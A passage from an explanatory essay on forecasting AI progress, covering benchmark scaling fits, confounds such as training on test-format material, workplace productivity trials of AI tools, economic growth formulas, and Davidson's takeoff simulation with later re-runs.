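For Meta's later models, the forecast missed by one point at 1.5 times the compute of the largest Llama and by five points at 11.5 times. It missed by more for some other developers' models, and their distance from the original compute range does not explain the difference. BLOOM's compute lies inside the range of the original four models, yet it scored only slightly above the 25% that guessing would give. Its developers trained it on text in many languages, and MMLU is in English.

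The typical miss in the table is 0.60 log-odds, or 0.38 without BLOOM, compared with 0.27 in the controlled experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model. Using 0.60 instead of 0.27 in the worked example raises the benchmark link's share of the final variance from 4% to 16%.

### What the slope mixes together

A slope fitted this way describes everything that tended to accompany extra compute. Models with more compute are usually newer, and developers of newer models have better methods, cleaner data and more knowledge of the tests. Suppose that the log-odds of success rise by b for each OOM of compute and by c for each year of other progress. If the compute of released models grows by one OOM every k years, a regression on compute alone gives a slope of

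b + ck

The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so k is 1.43. With b = 1.0 and c = 0.5, the fitted slope is 1.7, so an analyst would overestimate compute's effect by 70%.

This mistake doesn't affect the forecast as long as compute and methods keep advancing together. Over five years of fivefold annual growth, the fitted slope and the true formula both predict a gain of 6.0 log-odds. If compute grows at half that rate (in OOMs per year) while other progress continues, the true gain is 4.2 log-odds, but the regression predicts only 3.0. The method is therefore least reliable for predicting what happens if investment slows, a question that compute-based forecasts are often meant to answer.

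Adding the release date as a second variable helps only if the data include new models trained with little compute or old ones trained with a lot. Open models provide some such cases. Data quality is harder to include, because developers rarely publish enough about their training text for others to measure its quality.

### Predicting one score from others

Ruan and colleagues avoid comparing compute across developers. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests, then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly a general average, explained nearly 80% by itself. Within each family, this average rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the lines differed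 between families. They concluded that families share the same few underlying abilities and differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves from the three combinations to other tests, using 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and checked the fit against the other 30. The curves were smooth on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and the fit often located the rise in scores using only models that scored slightly above chance. When Ruan and colleagues varied which models they held out, the three combinations gave much lower errors than training compute in seven of eight comparisons.

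They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts remained reasonable, although those for mathematical word problems with plain prompting were somewhat inaccurate. This test is the best evidence for the approach because nobody could adjust the formulas after publication.

However, the approach needs the new model's scores on the standard tests. A developer can use it to predict how a finished model will probably do on an expensive test of agents, and it worked for GPT-4 when fitted only to weaker models, but nobody has scores for a model of 2030. A forecaster who starts from chips must still predict the three combinations from compute and choose a family whose efficiency the future model will share. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from compute within one family usually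 takes at least five models. Even then, the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

Training compute alone predicted scores better when they were averaged over many tests. Its predictions of the average score across all BBH tasks were reasonable even across model families. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging removed much of the noise, as it did in the controlled experiments of Gadre and colleagues.

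### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that much of the difference in efficiency between model families comes from how closely their training data resemble the tests. Without using the test questions themselves, a developer may add question-and-answer material to the pretraining text, or choose a mixture of texts because it raises benchmark scores.

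They evaluated 56 base models and fitted accuracy A to compute with an extra term for newer models:

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here r is the score from guessing, cₑ is the level of compute at which scores begin to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. An analyst could easily read this advantage as algorithmic progress. On the Llama slope above, 7 points near a score of 50% correspond to almost a doubling of compute.

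Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Giving this training only to the older models recreated a gap of similar size. After the adjustment, progress since November 2023, measured as the area between the old and new frontiers of score against compute, was one-sixth as large.

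A second experiment makes it unlikely that newer models did better merely by memorising the test questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model finds the most probable continuation, and on that measure newer models did no better than older ones. They had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple-choice items, like those in MMLU. Presenting MMLU in the continuation format removed the advantage. The newer models scored higher mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they knew more.

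Training on hundreds of thousands of worked problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the format of a test, so equal mathematics scores afterwards do not show that the newer models' earlier lead reflected no greater ability. They do show that targeted training that uses little compute can produce a gain that looks like the effect of a larger run. Among the older models, the same training also made scores easier to forecast. After 64,000 examples, the compute at which these models began to improve on MMLU fell from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the share of variation that a straight line explained rose from 63% to 95%.

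This weakens the inference from scores to underlying abilities in the method of Ruan and colleagues, who say that their assumptions do not account for test material in the training data. How much this harms a forecast depends on the forecast's purpose. A forecast of the MMLU score should include the effect of whatever developers do to raise it, while a forecast of economic effects should not count an improvement that appears only in the test format.

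Evidence on more recent tests is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, models released after the competition should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores imply. Data from 90 models showed a small shift in that direction, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

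### Fitting the attainable score

An analyst can also fit the best models at each level of compute instead of the average one, as Zhang and colleagues did with the line, described earlier, that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. They call this prescriptive scaling. They combined about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own, for models released between 2022 and 2026. They counted only the pretraining compute of the base model, which many post-trained versions can share. The line is an S-shaped function of log compute z:

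q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

The function σ runs from 0 to 1, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and β is its steepness. Ordinary regression would pull the line toward the middle of the data, so the fit used a penalty of 0.98 for each unit by which a model lies above the line and 0.02 for each unit below it. One model above the line therefore counts as much as 49 equally far below.

They could have fitted a line to the highest score at each level of compute, but a single outlier could then have distorted the fit. One post-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

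At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted line is at 83% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% for the hardest problems in the MATH set, and 42% for GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The average error of 2.2 percentage points in the previous section's check against later models refers to the share of models below the line, not to scores. An error of that size in the unfavourable direction would mean that 4.2% of new models beat a line that only 2% should beat. Using compute reduced the penalty on new models by about a fifth compared with a flat line.

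Zhang and colleagues also checked each regression line only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so these tests avoid extrapolation. The result supports a forecast of the benchmark scores developers will get next year from the amounts of compute used this year, but it is little evidence about a training run ten times larger than any before it.

### Gains that bypass pretraining

Reinforcement learning and extra compute for each answer can raise a score without lowering pretraining loss. Tools, such as a program that runs code, can do the same by letting a model check its work or avoid calculations it does badly. A regression on pretraining compute has no term for any of these effects.

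According to Zhang and colleagues, post-training raised scores most on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems, and much less on four other tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They did not separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of post-training. They also estimated how the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model changed between the earliest and latest models in their data.

| Test | Earliest | Latest | Change | Forecast from extra training text alone |
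|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% | 6.2 log-odds | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 log-odds | 40% |

The last column was calculated for this comparison. Models of the same size now train on more text, so their training compute has also grown. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, a factor of 7.5, or 0.88 OOM. At the worked example's slope of 1.5 log-odds per OOM, that adds 1.3 log-odds. A forecast that allowed only for this extra compute would have been 12 points too low on MMLU-Pro and 84 points too low on mathematics. Training on test-like material and better pretraining methods may each account for part of the difference.

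The slope changed as well. In the same fit, the effect of model size on the attainable MATH score was three times as large at the end of the period as at the start, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from zero to clearly positive. Someone who estimated the slope from the early models would have underestimated how much later developers gained from size.

The benefit of using more compute to answer a question can also depend on the model's size. Ruan and colleagues compared plain prompting on GSM8K with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and with *self-consistency*, which combines the answers from five such attempts. As models became more capable, the gain from writing out steps grew markedly, while the further gain from combining five attempts grew by a smaller amount. A forecaster who adds a fixed bonus for reasoning will therefore underestimate its effect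 on a larger model, at least until scores approach 100%.

More recent results suggest the same for harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares generations of models on six benchmarks, including research-level mathematics, programming and computer-security challenges. Later generations solved more tasks on all six. On four, they also used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, so a fixed token budget is now enough to solve more tasks. The token comparison covers only tasks that a model solved, but the effect on those four benchmarks was similar when restricted to tasks that every model solved.

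A benchmark score is incomplete data unless it is reported with the compute budget the model had for answering. If one developer reports a model's score at a high budget and another at a low one, the regression attributes the difference to pretraining. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a forecast from training compute alone would have predicted that GPT-5 would be less capable.

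### How errors in estimated compute bend the slope

Analysts know the compute of open models fairly well, except in cases such as Microsoft's Phi models, whose training text came partly from other models. Ruan and colleagues note that the Phi figures omit the compute used to generate that text, which makes the family look unusually efficient. The errors are larger for closed models, and they bias the regression as well as adding scatter.

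Suppose that the analyst's estimate of log compute equals the true value plus a random error that has nothing to do with the model's score. Models with the highest estimates will then tend to be ones whose compute the analyst overestimated. Their scores belong to smaller runs, so the fitted line is too flat. On average,

fitted slope = true slope × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute among the models and E is the variance of the error. The flattening depends on how widely the models are spread. Take a true slope of 1.5 log-odds per OOM and an error of 0.26 OOM, the figure calculated earlier for OpenAI's final training runs, and assume that the models' true compute is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

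| Spread of true compute | Fitted slope | Forecast for 100 times the compute, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 OOMs, as among the open models that Ruan and colleagues list | 1.45 | 95% |
| 1.5 OOMs | 1.10 | 90% |
| A factor of three | 0.33 | 66% |

With the true slope, the forecast would be 95%. The last row resembles a study of only leading closed models. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the error bar around the wrong slope without correcting the slope.

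The slope also comes out too flat if the analyst overestimates the compute of all closed models by the same 0.3 OOM and has accurate figures for open ones, because closed models are mostly at the top of the range. If the open models were all at one level of compute and the closed models two OOMs higher, a true slope of 1.5 would appear as 1.3. The slope can come out too steep if the analyst raises a model's compute estimate because it scores well. An analyst who infers closed models' compute from an older curve of score against compute will recover the older curve.

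## From benchmark scores to economic effects: trials, workplace data and growth estimates

Most trials of AI at work compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. This measures the effect of a single model, but the last step of the forecast depends on how much more work people finish when the model improves. To measure that, a researcher has to give different workers different models.

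### Trials that vary the model

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) studied 300 professional translators hired on freelancing websites. Each first translated a ten-minute text from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic without help. They then translated five more texts using one of 13 language models or, in the control group, no model. Experienced translators graded the results out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for every text that scored six or more.

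Merali (2025) repeated the design, under the same title, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating a vendor's contract. Participants earned $15 a task and another $15 if their work was graded at least five out of seven.

| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
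|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | About 6% less, not statistically significant |
| Grade of a person working with the model | 0.25 points higher | No change |
| Grade of the model working alone | Not reported | 0.51 points higher |

The translation result is the firmer of the two, although it depends somewhat on the formula. An alternative fit in the same paper, using the logarithm of time, gives a saving of about 9%. The models also covered only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute. Translators who were slow on the unaided text gained most, saving 21.1% per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones.

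The estimate for the other professions has a p-value of about 0.31, which implies a standard error as large as the estimate. A 90% interval would run from roughly 15% less time to 4% more. The model's release date predicted time better, with 8% less time for each year of progress. Merali attributes 56% of that reduction to compute and the rest to better methods, but the split relies on the same imprecise estimate.

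These slopes are so gentle that errors from earlier links have little effect on working time. The worked example had an error of 0.82 OOM in effective compute. If effective compute acts on work as training compute did in the trials, that error changes translation time by about 10% and the other professionals' time by 5%. Uncertainty about the slope matters much more. Five OOMs of growth would save the consultants, analysts and managers 26% of their time at the central estimate, but one standard error either way gives a range from no saving to 45%.

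Unlike speed, the quality of people's work on analysis and writing tasks did not improve with better models. People who used AI averaged a grade of about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without AI and more than six for the best models working alone. These users improved the drafts of weak models and made the drafts of strong ones worse. The bonus gave them no reason to aim above five, but submitting the best model's answer unchanged would probably have earned it. On this measure the elasticity is zero, so even a perfect forecast of model capability would not help predict the quality of the finished work.

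Merali's participants used a text-only chat window with few tools, so the trial may understate what current systems add. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps with outside software, compared with $1.58 on the other tasks.

### From code written to software used

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record what they produce. Trials conflict on whether AI makes them faster or slower. METR's randomised trial, published in 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists this trial beside other controlled experiments in which developers completed isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. The tools tested in all these experiments have since changed a great deal.

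He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other developers review before it is merged. The company came close to its goal or passed it, depending on the measure. Pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09, and merged pull requests per engineer rose by a factor of 2.31.

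Much of that rise would probably have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The average effect over all months since adoption was about 22%. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave averages of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. A forecaster who took the headline figure as the effect of AI would start well above all of these estimates.

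He and colleagues read their results as an upper bound because the company had chosen unusually favourable conditions, with no limits on its developers' use of AI. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance, while in newer ones it was 44%. Reviewers also had more work, each handling twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, but the data do not show what the added code was worth.

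Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain into later stages of software development, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

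| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The implied elasticity from lines of code to releases is about 0.09. The gain may shrink further after release. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

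Their explanation is that people remain the bottleneck. At each stage, output Y combines what arrives from the previous stage, X, with human effort, H:

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If, for illustration, X and H both start at one and have equal weights, doubling X raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26%. Adding more code could not raise output beyond about 26% unless human effort also grew.

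The elasticity of this link starts at a half and falls towards zero, so the chain becomes less and less sensitive to errors in forecasting how much code AI will write. This depends on people still doing the later stages. If AI takes over reviewing and releasing software, a formula fitted to data from 2022 to 2026 will predict too small an effect. The spread of automated review at He's company suggests that this shift has begun.

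Developers chose when to start using the tools, so part of the measured gain could reflect developers who were about to become busier, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before adoption. An estimate for a broader group of 160,000 developers is much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

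### Benchmarks against paid work

A high score on a capability index may not mean that a model can do a job. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) published a new round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, met its standard for an employee.

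Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than economic effects. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of people and choose tasks that a program can grade, and developers often train models for the tests. However, 11 tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and a pass mark hides progress below it. A model that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save an employee many hours even though it fails.

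Scores have risen quickly on a larger test, the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, which took people 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the best model passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026. That is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds in about 13 months.

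The index also agrees roughly with the ECI. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the top ECI score in October, passed 21.3% and 20.8% of the freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which tied behind them, passed 17.9% and 17.1%. With 240 projects, gaps this small could be due to chance. The next model, Claude Fable 5.2, nearly doubled the best of these results.

Part of the progress came from "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported a record 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, says its new results came from pairing newer models with stronger scaffolding. The projects exclude client conversations, physical work and jobs that last for months, so passing 41% of them does not mean automating 41% of remote work.

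Estimates of AI's economic effects depend as much on the quality of work required as on the choice of task. Fortune (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which AI produced work that a manager could use without edits in about 65% of tasks in late 2025. The chance of reaching "superior" quality never exceeded 50%, however much time the model had. A forecaster therefore needs to know what quality employers will require before using a benchmark score to estimate savings.

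The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and work is widening. Citing internal data from OpenAI and Google, he says that the real tasks AI can complete are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's time horizon imply, and that the length of tasks it can complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. The OpenAI growth data cover only four months at one company, but they provide evidence about research work as employees do it, which no public benchmark does.

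### Four factors in a growth estimate

Turning savings on tasks into national output requires a small chain of its own. The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which both of Merali's papers use as their starting point, multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saved on each × labour's share of cost

The formula applies Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of the whole. Merali keeps the formula and changes two of its inputs.

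| Input | Acemoglu | Merali (2024) | Merali (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving or productivity gain per task | 27% | 61.2% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.9% | 19.9% |

The estimates differ by a factor of up to 28, or 1.45 orders of magnitude. The result of this formula is proportional to each input. The share worth automating accounts for a factor of 4.3 in both of Merali's estimates, and the saving per task accounts for a further factor of 2.3 in the 2024 estimate and 6.5 in the 2025 one.

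Part of the last factor arises because Merali enters a 175.1% increase in output per hour as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task, and a 64% saving gives a national gain of 7.2% instead of 19.9%. The same conversion lowers the 2024 estimate to about 4.3%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so we should not expect it to be accurate when output per hour nearly triples. After the conversion, the share worth automating explains most of the remaining difference from Acemoglu's figure.

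Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras and other equipment. Merali objects that language models have no such costs, and reports that the models' answers for all 300 translators cost less than a dollar. That was true of short chats in 2024, but agents use far more computing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of AI per pull request rose more than tenfold. These sums are still small beside an engineer's pay, but they leave out the time people spend checking the results. The true share is probably well above 23% for office work and below 100%.

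Merali's 2024 estimate of the economic gain from AI depends little on its forecast of computing power. It assumes that training runs will grow from about 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, which raises the gain per task from 40.2% to 61.2%. If that forecast were off by a factor of ten, the estimated ten-year gain would change by only about half a percentage point.

The stage of production at which the saving is measured matters more. If every exposed task gained as much as GitHub developers' commits, which rose 2.8-fold, the formula would give 7.3%. If every task gained only as much as their releases, which rose 1.3-fold, it would give 2.6%. Neither number is a forecast, because software is an extreme case, but trials of single tasks measure something closer to commits than to releases.

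All three columns of the table also share two inputs, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. If the true share of exposed tasks is twice 19.9%, every estimate doubles. The formula also assumes a fixed set of tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research. Merali therefore regards the results as possible lower bounds. Models that simulate investment and growth together try to include such feedback.

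### What revenue adds

AI companies' sales point to larger effects than the workplace studies do. Based on the figures from Anthropic's filing given earlier, a forecast that the company's revenue would keep pace with its compute costs in the year to the second quarter of 2026 would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. Customers renew and expand contracts with their own money, so their spending is harder to dismiss than a test score.

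Revenue measures what buyers pay, though, and the benefit can be larger or smaller. It leaves out any value customers get beyond the price, and it includes spending on experiments they may abandon. One company's growth may also come at a rival's expense. At He's company, monthly spending per developer on the coding tool, which the seller would record as revenue, rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

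A sale of AI does not by itself raise national productivity. If a firm pays $100 for AI that replaces $100 of labour, its costs don't change, and the gain comes only from savings beyond the price. Sales are also still small relative to the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter was below $52 billion, less than 0.2% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of that revenue came from customers abroad.

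## Simulations that run the whole chain

Some forecasters program every link of the chain into one simulation, in which better AI attracts money and speeds up research, and both produce better AI. If its formulas are right, such a simulation can show what date follows from a set of inputs and which inputs move that date most.

### Drawing the inputs at random

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the forecaster gives each uncertain input a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer draws a random value for each input, runs the chain and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the threshold for some capability is 8 ± 3 OOMs away and that effective compute grows by 1 ± 0.15 OOMs a year. One draw might be 6.6 and 1.1, which gives six years, and another might be 11 and 0.9, which gives about twelve. The results form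 a distribution of dates. The simulation has no difficulty with curved links and feedback, which the variance formula handles badly.

Running the simulation more times makes the calculation more exact but doesn't improve the forecast. If 10% of 10,000 runs end before 2030, the sampling error on that 10% is only 0.3 percentage points, even if every input was a guess. An input that the forecaster enters as a single number adds nothing to the spread of the results, however uncertain it is.

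*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a forecast changes when an input changes, an effect that depends on the values of the other inputs. Raising the threshold from 8 to 11 OOMs delays arrival by 3 years. Lowering growth from 1 to 0.85 OOMs a year delays it by 1.4 years. Making both changes delays it by 4.9 years, half a year more than the sum of the separate delays, because slower growth adds more time when there are more OOMs to cover.

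### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's forecast, which divided the distance to a compute threshold by a growth rate. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, a period known as *takeoff*. His *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. This definition covers what AI could do, and Davidson warns that his economic results leave out various delays in adoption.

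In Davidson's model, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate. Davidson's best guess is that, with the methods of 2022, 20% automation takes a training run of 10³² FLOP and full automation takes 10³⁶. The difference of four OOMs is called the *effective FLOP gap*. Davidson based it on seven considerations, including how abilities change with brain size in animals, and gave it a range of one to nine OOMs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer called the gap the most important parameter.

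In the model, two feedback loops speed up the crossing. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending on training grows faster. AI also takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

Davidson's calculation illustrates how strong the research loop could become. If 20,000 researchers now take two years to double software efficiency, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling takes 100 times as much labor by the time AI can do all cognitive work, because the easy discoveries are gone. A developer that had used 10³² FLOP over four months to train such a system could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips. If the work could be divided perfectly, the copies would supply the necessary 4 million researcher-years in under a month.

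Research can't be divided perfectly among more researchers, so the model limits the gains from extra research input in two ways. First, it raises research inputs to a power, called the *parallelisation penalty*, before adding them to past progress. At a power of 0.7, twice as many researchers produce 1.6 times as much progress, and at 0.1 only 1.07 times as much. Second, it uses a substitution formula, like the one Demirer and colleagues fitted to software production, in which the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. Davidson set the formula's exponent ρ at −0.5. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited AI labour then raises output at most fourfold. Demirer and colleagues estimated ρ = −3 from the software data, which limits the rise to 26%. Software releases may be a poor guide to AI research, but a forecaster who used that value would get much weaker feedback.

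The full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. Davidson's best-guess inputs give full automation in about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the model's median as 2043. The two dates are compatible because the median of many runs need not match a single run with best-guess inputs. Davidson put the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at 50%, and less than ten years at 80%, but said these probabilities were not robust.

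### The model with newer inputs

In 2025 an analyst, probably John Crox, re-ran the model with two changes. Davidson's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data showed growth of about twelvefold a year, from a four- to fivefold rise in physical compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The other change was to the estimate of how much AI could already do. The analyst judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate 1–10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. Those systems had used roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, as Davidson had estimated, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

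| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and efficiency only | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of present automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Adding these gains gives a date around the end of 2026, but the model gives one two years later. When the requirement is lower, less growth is needed, so speeding it up saves less time. Multiplying the proportional reductions gives a closer estimate. Counting from 2022, when the simulation starts, faster growth cuts the original 18-year wait to 71% of its length, and the lower requirement cuts it to 56%. Multiplying the two gives 40%, or about seven years, which puts the date in early 2029.

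Faster growth alone shortens the wait by less than a third, even though growth of twelvefold a year is 2.7 times as fast as growth of 2.5-fold, measured in orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that the model caps training at 10% of the world's compute, and a share that rises faster reaches the cap sooner. Davidson's original run also included an acceleration after investors wake up, so part of the faster growth was already in the forecast.

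The distance from 1% to 100% automation affects the forecast date more than the estimate of present automation does. The analyst's low and high values for that distance, 4.5 and 8 OOMs of effective compute, are 3.5 OOMs apart, a difference of more than three years if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. No one has measured present automation directly, but the model compresses the early stages, so going from 1% to 10% takes only about one OOM. A tenfold disagreement about today's AI therefore changes the date by about a year at the same growth rate.

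The analyst also varied the inputs together, in a separate spreadsheet that allowed for slower growth in spending.

| Scenario | AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Growth of compute and efficiency | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | Continues at current rates | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | Slows modestly | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | Slows sharply | About 2035 |

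The average was about 2030. The outer scenarios set every input to an extreme at once, which a Monte Carlo simulation with independent draws would seldom do. If each of three independent inputs had a 10% chance of being as extreme as the aggressive scenario assumes, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But the inputs are probably related, since someone who thinks today's AI can do a lot will tend to think the remaining distance is short.

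Alexander very likely describes the same work. He credits Crox with a 2025 report card on Davidson's model that used Epoch AI's numbers and moved the model's date to 2030. He gives expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and observed growth of 10.7-fold, while the re-run gives 2.5-fold and 12-fold. The figures could differ because each combines the components in its own way.

The re-run leaves out the share of a developer's compute spending that goes to a training run, which is where the evidence from company accounts is most useful. Its central scenario put the data centers for the leading models of 2027 at about $10 billion. The analyst later accepted that they would probably cost more, since GPT-4.5's training run had taken only about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute spending. If that share is typical, the forecast of the training run may still be right, but the developer would need far more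 money than the scenario assumed.

### What feedback does to errors

In a chain without feedback, an error in the growth rate adds the same amount to the forecast's error every year. With feedback, the extra progress also raises the growth rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that effective compute starts out growing by one OOM a year and that each OOM gained adds 0.3 OOMs a year to the rate. The growth-rate error is 0.15 OOMs a year, as in the earlier worked example.

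| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after five years | 5 OOMs | 11.6 OOMs |
| Added progress if the starting rate is 0.15 higher | 0.75 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| Time to gain 8 OOMs | 8 years | 4.1 years |
| Time saved if the starting rate is 0.15 higher | 1.0 years | 0.3 years |

Feedback more than doubles the error in the amount of progress by a given year, but cuts the error in the arrival date by two-thirds. Progress is so fast near the end that a large error in how much progress a threshold requires changes its date only slightly. In the re-run's central case, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about ten OOMs during 2028 and 2029, so misjudging a threshold by one OOM would shift its date by only two or three months. A one-year error in the date, however, would mean misjudging AI capability at that time by about five OOMs.

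The strength of the feedback is also uncertain. If it were 0.2 or 0.4 in the example instead of 0.3, progress after five years would be 8.6 or 16 OOMs, a wider range than the growth-rate error produces. Back-testing can't determine the strength, because AI has only recently begun to contribute to AI research. A simulation of the whole chain can therefore give a fairly narrow range of dates but little information about what happens before or after them.

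### Investment as a result of the model

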